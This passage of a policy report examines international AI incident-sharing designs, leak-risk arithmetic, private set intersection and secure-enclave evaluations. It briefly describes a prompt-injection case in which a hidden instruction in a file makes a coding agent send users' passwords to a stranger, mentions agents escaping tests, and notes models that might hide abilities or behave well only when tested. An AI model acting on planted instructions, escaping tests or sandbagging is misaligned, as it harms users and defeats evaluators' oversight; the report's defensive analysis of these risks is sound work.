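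The planned line between Washington and Beijing would probably not have carried this warning, even though China may well use some of the same algorithms. A discovery made during a test is not an accident, and Karson and Koh's definition would exclude it until somebody used the weakness to cause serious harm.

### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for AI incident reporting. It would include the everyday failures and near misses that a crisis line would leave out. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) quotes his call for a "practical and flexible approach" to governing AI.

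The pilot would cover organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. Including users is its most useful feature for countries that have many of them but no frontier developer. Suppose a medical assistant gives a dangerous answer about one drug a few times a year in each of eight countries. Each health ministry might blame its own cases on careless staff, but someone who saw all eight sets of reports would suspect the model. The hospitals could discover the pattern without the developer's help, although only the developer could confirm the cause and fix it.

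Singapore would be a plausible host for the pilot. It has led several of the AI institutes' joint testing exercises, and it deals with both Washington and Beijing. Like aviation's voluntary systems, the pilot could not measure how common a failure was, and it would attract organisations that already take safety seriously. Its organisers would also have to decide whether one body should hold the reports or each country should keep its own and send only summaries. For ordinary failures by AI users, a small central store seems reasonable, provided that hospitals remove patients' details first. Working attacks on a model need stricter treatment, so the pilot could leave them out at the start.

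Singapore does not appear to have named any participants or a starting date since Wong's proposal.

### One form for many channels

Participants in any of these arrangements would need to describe incidents the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory. The table applies the main groups of criteria to the imaginary medical assistant.

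| Group | What a report might contain |
|---|---|
| Basic details | Wrong dose advised in a hospital in March; link to the hospital's statement |
| Harm | Physical injury; one patient needed intensive care |
| People affected | Patients and nurses |
| Economic setting | Health care; advice to staff |
| Data and input | A nurse's typed question and the patient's notes |
| Model | A general-purpose model that a software company had adapted |
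| Task and output | Recommending a dose |

The OECD distinguishes between an AI incident, which has led to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. If an AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse noticed in time, the nurse could report a hazard, which is close to what aviation calls a near miss.

Like the formats for cyber threat data, the form works with or without a hub. A central body could sort and count thousands of reports by type of harm, and two governments could exchange reports directly without translating each other's categories. Its coded entries would also provide the common categories needed for hit/no-hit matching. Karson and Koh list the framework as one possible basis for the form that the United States and China will need. China can use the published form even though it does not belong to the OECD.

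The form is best at describing harm, so it would be a poor way to report a test result or a jailbreak that nobody has used yet. Parties would also need to add handling labels, like those of the Traffic Light Protocol, and rules on use, because agreeing on a form does not settle who may read a completed one.

The OECD also runs an incidents monitor, which automatically searches news articles and groups them into events. It covers many countries at little cost to their governments, but it can record only what the press has reported. It would have recorded nothing about Anthropic's visa applications until the company disclosed them. It might also have counted the four break-ins during Irregular's tests as unrelated, as the press did for months. Confidential reports from companies would fill that gap, but the OECD cannot compel anyone to send them.

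### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Several governments want to go further than a common form. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Finland and Norway had already made a call of their own in September.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the need for "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management". According to The Next Web, the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. A company could therefore keep the promise by sending an alert a month after the incident.

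The declaration is more specific about evaluation data. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would be a hub that stores data, which the AI institutes' network does not yet have. The declaration says the repository could include stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). General results would be useful to countries that cannot run the tests themselves, but detailed protocols are riskier to publish, so much will depend on who decides what counts as "non-sensitive".

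The United States and China did not sign the declaration. Neither did Britain, which has one of the strongest testing institutes, or Amazon, Google and Meta, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The declaration remains open, so some may still join. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to share alerts regardless of their government's view, but the US government showed in September that it could ask them to withhold models from an ally, and it might also ask them to withhold alerts.

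A UN channel could in principle include every country. Al Jazeera reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework would be an obvious place for an exchange of incident reports, though it need not include one. Belfield's proposal for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would go further.

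China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson said talks with the United States should be pursued as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A bilateral channel is therefore the one arrangement that both governments currently support.

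### Is a global hub worth having?

People in every country use AI models from a handful of companies, and a failure can appear first in a country that belongs to no small information-sharing group. A global hub would be most likely to detect it. A global hub would also be fairer, because a country's chance of an early warning now depends on how close its relations with the United States are, even though its hospitals and banks may run the same software as those elsewhere.

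Leaks are the most serious objection. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, as in the earlier example of the AI institutes, a report sent to the other 192 members of the UN would leak with a probability of about 98%. With a 0.1% chance each, the probability would still be about 17%, which is too high for a report describing a working attack on an unrepaired model.

A hub could, however, limit what each member receives. It could let members bar one another from their records, as Interpol does, but the United States would then probably bar most countries from its most sensitive reports, leaving those countries little better off than today. The hub could more easily reconcile fairness with secrecy by telling all members what to replace or switch off, and giving details of the flaw only to those able to repair it. The encryption announcement did roughly this without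 a hub, but only because two companies chose to make it.

Governments could also block a hub or withhold information from it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the Council's decisions. The General Assembly could recommend an exchange by majority vote, but it could not make the United States or China contribute. A hub without American reports would miss most frontier developers, and one without Chinese reports would miss many of the open-weight models that poorer countries use.

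Governments would also need time to agree on a hub. Six companies with similar interests took about a year to settle the terms of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. Guterres has allowed the same time for a global agreement, which seems optimistic. If negotiations took longer, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime, and the first serious incident might come before the hub opened.

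These objections are much weaker for a modest hub that keeps a list of national contacts, maintains the common form and publishes lessons from reports without identifying anyone. It would hold little worth stealing. Trump says he opposes restrictions on what a country's companies can build, and this hub would impose none. It could also begin with few members. If Singapore's pilot adopted the OECD's form, a country that joined two years later could read the earlier reports and add its own without converting any of them.

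## One incident and one test result sent through each design

The choice between a hub and direct exchange affects how easily reports leak and how easily people notice a pattern in them. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose twelve developers and AI institutes hold ten confidential reports each. Each party has a 2% chance per year of leaking everything it holds. A hub has a 5% chance, because a larger collection attracts more attackers. The leaks are independent.

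### Leaks, losses and missed patterns

A report stays secret only if every holder keeps it secret. If only its owner and the hub hold it, the chance of a leak within a year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If the owner sends it to two peers instead, three parties hold it and the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 5.9%. If all twelve parties hold it, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or 21.5%.

Two developers may each hold half of a pattern. One knows that somebody is stealing its customers' passwords, and the other has found the trick that makes this possible. A hub that reads every report always sees both halves. If each developer instead sends its report to two of the other eleven parties, chosen at random, the chance that somebody sees both is 58%. Nobody does if the first developer picks one of the 45 pairs, out of 55, that leave out the second, and the second then picks one of the 28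 pairs that leave out the first developer and both of its recipients. The chance of that is 45/55 × 28/55, or 42%.

| Who holds each report | Chance that it leaks in a year | Reports exposed by one leak | Chance that somebody sees both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner and a hub | 6.9% | 120 at the hub | 100% |
| The owner and two peers | 5.9% | About 30 at an average peer | 58% |
| The owner and three peers | 7.8% | About 40 at an average peer | 85% |
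| All twelve parties | 21.5% | 120 at any party | 100% |
| All twelve parties and a hub | 25.5% | 120 at any holder | 100% |

The number of copies affects the risk more than the shape of the network does. The risk differs by one percentage point between the hub and the two-peer exchange, but it more than triples under either design if every party gets a copy.

The two designs also leak similar numbers of reports on average, about eight a year with the hub and seven with two peers. But the hub would leak all 120 reports at once about every twenty years, while some party in the two-peer exchange would leak about one year in five, usually exposing around 30. If the reports are merely embarrassing, the average is a fair guide to the harm. If they describe unrepaired flaws, one leak of 120 is probably worse than four leaks of 30, because developers could not fix all the flaws before attackers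 began using them.

### Changing the assumptions

A hub with a 5% risk of a leak is about as dangerous as two and a half peers with a 2% risk each. If the parties' own risk is above about 2.5%, the hub is safer than two peers. Real organisations may well be above that level. Cyentia, which studies data on security breaches, puts the yearly chance of a breach at 25% for the thousand largest American companies. That figure would give a 29% chance of a leak with the hub and 58% with two peers, though it is too high for this model because many breaches would never reach a safety team's files. A careless hub with a 10% risk, however, would be slightly riskier than sending each report to five peers, who would also almost always see the pattern.

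The chance of spotting a pattern also depends on how many of its pieces someone needs to see. If three parties each hold one piece and all three are needed, the chance that anyone in the two-peer exchange sees the whole pattern falls to 15%. But if four parties have each had a case of the same problem, and any two cases are enough to reveal it, somebody will see two of them more than 99.9% of the time. The break-ins during Irregular's tests were of this second kind, so even a little direct sharing would probably have revealed the common supplier, if the recipients had read what they received.

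Deleting copies early is an easy way to reduce the risk of a leak. If a copy is equally likely to leak in any month, twelve copies kept for three months are as risky as three copies kept for a year. Developers could therefore warn everybody about a flaw at fairly low risk, if they fixed it quickly and the recipients actually deleted the report.

The least realistic assumption is that leaks are independent. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) cites a security company's finding that 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day. Suppose all twelve parties use the same software, and about half of each party's 2% risk comes from a flaw in it that would expose them all at once. The chance that a report held by all twelve leaks then falls from 21.5% to 12.4%, because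 the leaks tend to happen in the same years. But all 120 reports now have a 1% chance each year of leaking at once, even in the two-peer exchange. Shared software therefore removes much of the protection that direct exchange offers against a very large loss.

### A flaw in several developers' products

Suppose developer A finds that a hidden instruction in a file can make its coding agent send the user's passwords to a stranger. The agents of developers B and C have the same flaw. B has received complaints about stolen passwords but cannot explain the thefts, and C has noticed nothing.

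| Step | Storing hub | Direct exchange | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes a report | A and the hub know the attack | A, B and an unaffected developer, D, know it | Only A knows it; the others can match against a coded description |
| Somebody makes the connection | The hub connects A's report with B's complaints | B recognises the cause of its complaints | A and B learn that they have matching records |
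| The details go further | With A's permission, the hub tells B and C | Nobody thinks to tell C | A tells B, and also C if a directory lists C's coding agent |
| Who ends up with the attack | A, B, C and the hub | A, B and D | A, B and C |

Direct exchange worked for B in this example because A chose B as a recipient. If A had picked its two recipients at random, it would have had a 65% chance of missing both affected developers and a 1 in 55 chance of reaching both. A real developer would do better because it knows which rivals sell coding agents, but it might not think of a small foreign company that has adapted an open-weight model.

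In the hybrid, matching alone would not have helped C, because it finds only parties that already have a record of a problem, and C had none. The directory fills that gap by listing who makes which kind of product, which is mostly public information. Three parties then hold the attack, as many as in the direct exchange, but here all three can use it to fix something. The hub design adds a fourth holder, which raises the yearly chance of a leak from 5.9% to 10.6%.

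### A result for an unreleased model

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says the British AI institute was the only non-American body with access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

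Suppose in a similar case the institute cannot publish the result until the model's release three months later. At the start, the institute knows the test questions, the model's answers and the score. The developer knows how the model works but may not know the questions.

If the institute sends everything to a storing hub, the hub's staff also learn what the developer is about to release. If the staff pass the result to all twelve members, the chance of a leak before release is about 7%. More seriously, some of those members are the developer's competitors, who would learn about the model even without a leak. A hub that serves both companies and governments would therefore have to store test results in a separate section that only the institutes could read.

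In a direct exchange, the British institute sends the full result to its American counterpart, which can compare it with its own. The developer has to trust only one more organisation, but Kenya and Canada learn nothing.

In a hybrid, the British institute would keep the questions and answers and send all members only a short warning about the danger. An institute that needed to know more could ask the developer for permission to run its own test, so the British institute would not have to share its test. This works only if the developer can let a foreign tester use the model without handing it over, and the tester can keep its questions from the developer. Secure enclaves can make both possible, but the records of incidents and flaws need other methods.

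### Finding a match without showing the records

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common. Suppose A wants to know whether B has a record with code *x*. A turns the code into a number, *H*(*x*), raises it to a random power *r*, and sends the result to B, which cannot tell what code it came from. B raises that result to the power of its own secret key, *K*, and sends it back. A then undoes the power *r*, which leaves *H*(*x*)<sup>*K*</sup>. B also sends A its own codes in the same form, and A looks for identical values. Both sides use arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out *K* from the results.

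A learns which of its codes match, and B learns only how many codes A checked. Unlike the encoded lists on FIU.net, B's list can't be used to test guesses without B's help, so B can limit the number of attempts. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) also describes a stricter version that reveals only how many entries match. That would suit a developer deciding whether a rival is worth contacting.

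Arpaci and colleagues extended the method to larger groups and made it reveal only entries shared by a minimum number of parties. They designed it for 106 Canadian research and educational institutions that send their network logs, unencrypted, to a central body called CANARIE. An outside address that contacts several institutions within a short time probably belongs to an attacker, but CANARIE also receives all the innocent addresses in order to find it.

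In the new method, the institutions share a secret key that CANARIE does not have. If the minimum is three, each institution uses the key to turn an address into a curve and sends CANARIE one point on it. Any two points fit some curve of the right kind, so they reveal nothing, but three points fit one only if they came from the same address, apart from a negligible chance of coincidence. CANARIE then tells the institutions concerned which of their points matched, and never sees the address. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, the calculation took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have taken days.

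AI developers could use this method to look for faulty suppliers. Each would enter the names of the suppliers involved in its incidents, and a name would be revealed only if three developers had entered it. Irregular's name would have appeared once three of its customers had recorded their breaches. The method assumes that the central body and the members do not collude. If it had the key, the central body could test guesses, as members of FIU.net can. Arpaci and colleagues offer a version that resists collusion but requires more messages between the parties.

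### Calculating with locked data

Secure computation can calculate a result, such as a total or an average, from several parties' data without any of them showing their data to the others. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes a trial in which seven large companies combined records of about 50 security incidents. Each company encrypted its data before sending it. The system ran its calculations on the encrypted data, and every company then had to use its own key to help decrypt the result.

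All seven companies said they blocked unauthorised connections to their networks, but attacks through such connections still caused many of the most expensive losses. An exchange could study AI incidents in the same way, for example to learn which safeguards were in place when agents escaped from tests. With only seven members, though, a total can reveal one member's losses. If six of them had no losses of a certain kind and told each other so, they would know that the whole amount belonged to the seventh.

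Running a language model this way is much harder, because each answer takes billions of calculations. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of testing Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 questions. The times for the whole test are extrapolated from the paper's times for a single question.

| Method | Time per question | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
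|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted third party runs the test | 0.053 seconds | 5 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 5 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure computation | 12.3 seconds | 18 hours | 199,000 gigabytes |

Rajore and colleagues label the enclave "hub and spoke" and secure computation "P2P". The labels fit because both parties send their data to the enclave, whereas in secure computation their machines communicate directly. Secure computation removes the need to trust a central machine, but it needs about 39 gigabytes of traffic per question and requires both sides to know the model's architecture. Researchers have since improved it, but it is still far from handling a realistic test of an AI agent. *FuseFSS* (2026) measured speed on inputs of 128 tokens (word fragments), one input at a time, while an agent may read many thousands of tokens in a single task.

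### A model and a test inside a sealed machine

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Before a test, the developer and the tester each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If both approve the code, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave then runs the test, sends the result to whoever is entitled to it, and shuts down.

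The developer may also want to hide some of its own code from the tester. It can do so if a program confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The early trials used public models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by the British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. The participants ran GPT-2, an old and very small model, on five biology questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not its questions.

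*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors. The model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the enclave, $2.61 outside it, and $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The enclave had so little memory that the researchers had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51% on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version on the graphics chip, so a tester could underestimate what the full model can do. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of the extra cost.

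In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such tests of a company's private model with private questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single graphics chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that had never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI institute tested it with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The participants published neither the scores nor the total cost. They put the extra computing at under 5%, citing the chip's maker, and said the main burden was legal agreements and code review.

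Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the testers' questions. The technical report is more cautious about secrecy. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against its users, and here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code because Gemini relies on some private Google code. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. The pilot still protected the questions much better than sending them to Google in readable form would have, but an institute with a dangerous biology test should insist on a different cloud provider and an independent check.

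Such checks are expensive. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing a different Google system for processing private data. Developing the technology has also needed outside funding. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models in enclaves. Much of this cost is fixed, so an exchange could reduce it by having one review that all its members accept. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests of private models, which could lead to common standards.

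The largest models do not fit on one chip, so their enclaves will have to cover many chips. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Running a test on several makers' enclaves brings back the problem of extra copies. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a false result less likely, but a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the questions.

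Even a perfect enclave would be better for measuring what a model can do than for fixing it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that secret questions stop a developer from training its model to hide an ability or to behave well only during the test. They also stop the developer from learning what went wrong. In the 2026 pilots, Google could see neither the questions nor Gemini's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. When the British institute broke OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI could repair them because the testers explained each attack. A tester that finds a serious flaw using an enclave will still have to decide how much to reveal.

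### Mismatched reports and false inputs

Private matching requires identical codes, which reports of the same incident rarely produce. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases of AI incidents and found that they had different fields and data structures and slightly different scopes. A person can recognize the same incident despite such differences, but a computer comparing encrypted codes cannot, because changing one letter in a report changes its whole code.

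A more forgiving method measures how much two records overlap by dividing the number of features they share by the number of distinct features across the two. Suppose one developer writes "agent emailed passwords after reading hidden instruction" and another writes "malicious document made assistant leak credentials". These reports describe the same attack but share no words, so their similarity is zero. If the developers chose from a fixed list of categories instead, the first might enter "coding agent, hidden instruction, file, stolen password" and the second "coding agent, hidden instruction, web page, stolen password". They would share three of five features, a similarity of 60%, which is enough to justify a telephone call.

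*AI Security Priorities* calls for standard ways of classifying incidents, and each member could run the same language model on its own computers to assign the categories. That would make the reports more consistent, but a new kind of failure might not fit any category, and those are the failures members most need to compare.

These methods generally protect data on the assumption that everyone follows the agreed steps, and even versions that detect cheating during the calculation cannot detect false data entered at the start. Arpaci and colleagues point out that a participant in private set intersection can find out whether others have certain items by entering them, even if it does not have them itself. A developer could enter every common type of flaw and learn which ones its rival had recorded. The rival can cap the number of entries, but a low cap also makes honest searches harder.

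Leaving something out is easier still. Suppose each of the two developers in the first example has only an 80% chance of sharing its half of the pattern. The hub then receives both halves 64% of the time instead of always. In the two-peer exchange, the chance that someone sees both halves falls from 58% to 43%. The 43% includes cases in which a developer withheld its own half but received the other's. In this example, whether developers share what they know therefore matters about as much as the choice of design.

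A developer could load a safer model into an enclave than the one it sells. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing a fingerprint of the tested model so users can check that the same model is answering them. This would require the developer to serve users from enclaves too, which could be expensive for a product with millions of customers. An incident report can also have a fingerprint, but that would show only that nobody had changed the report since the developer sent it, not that it was complete.
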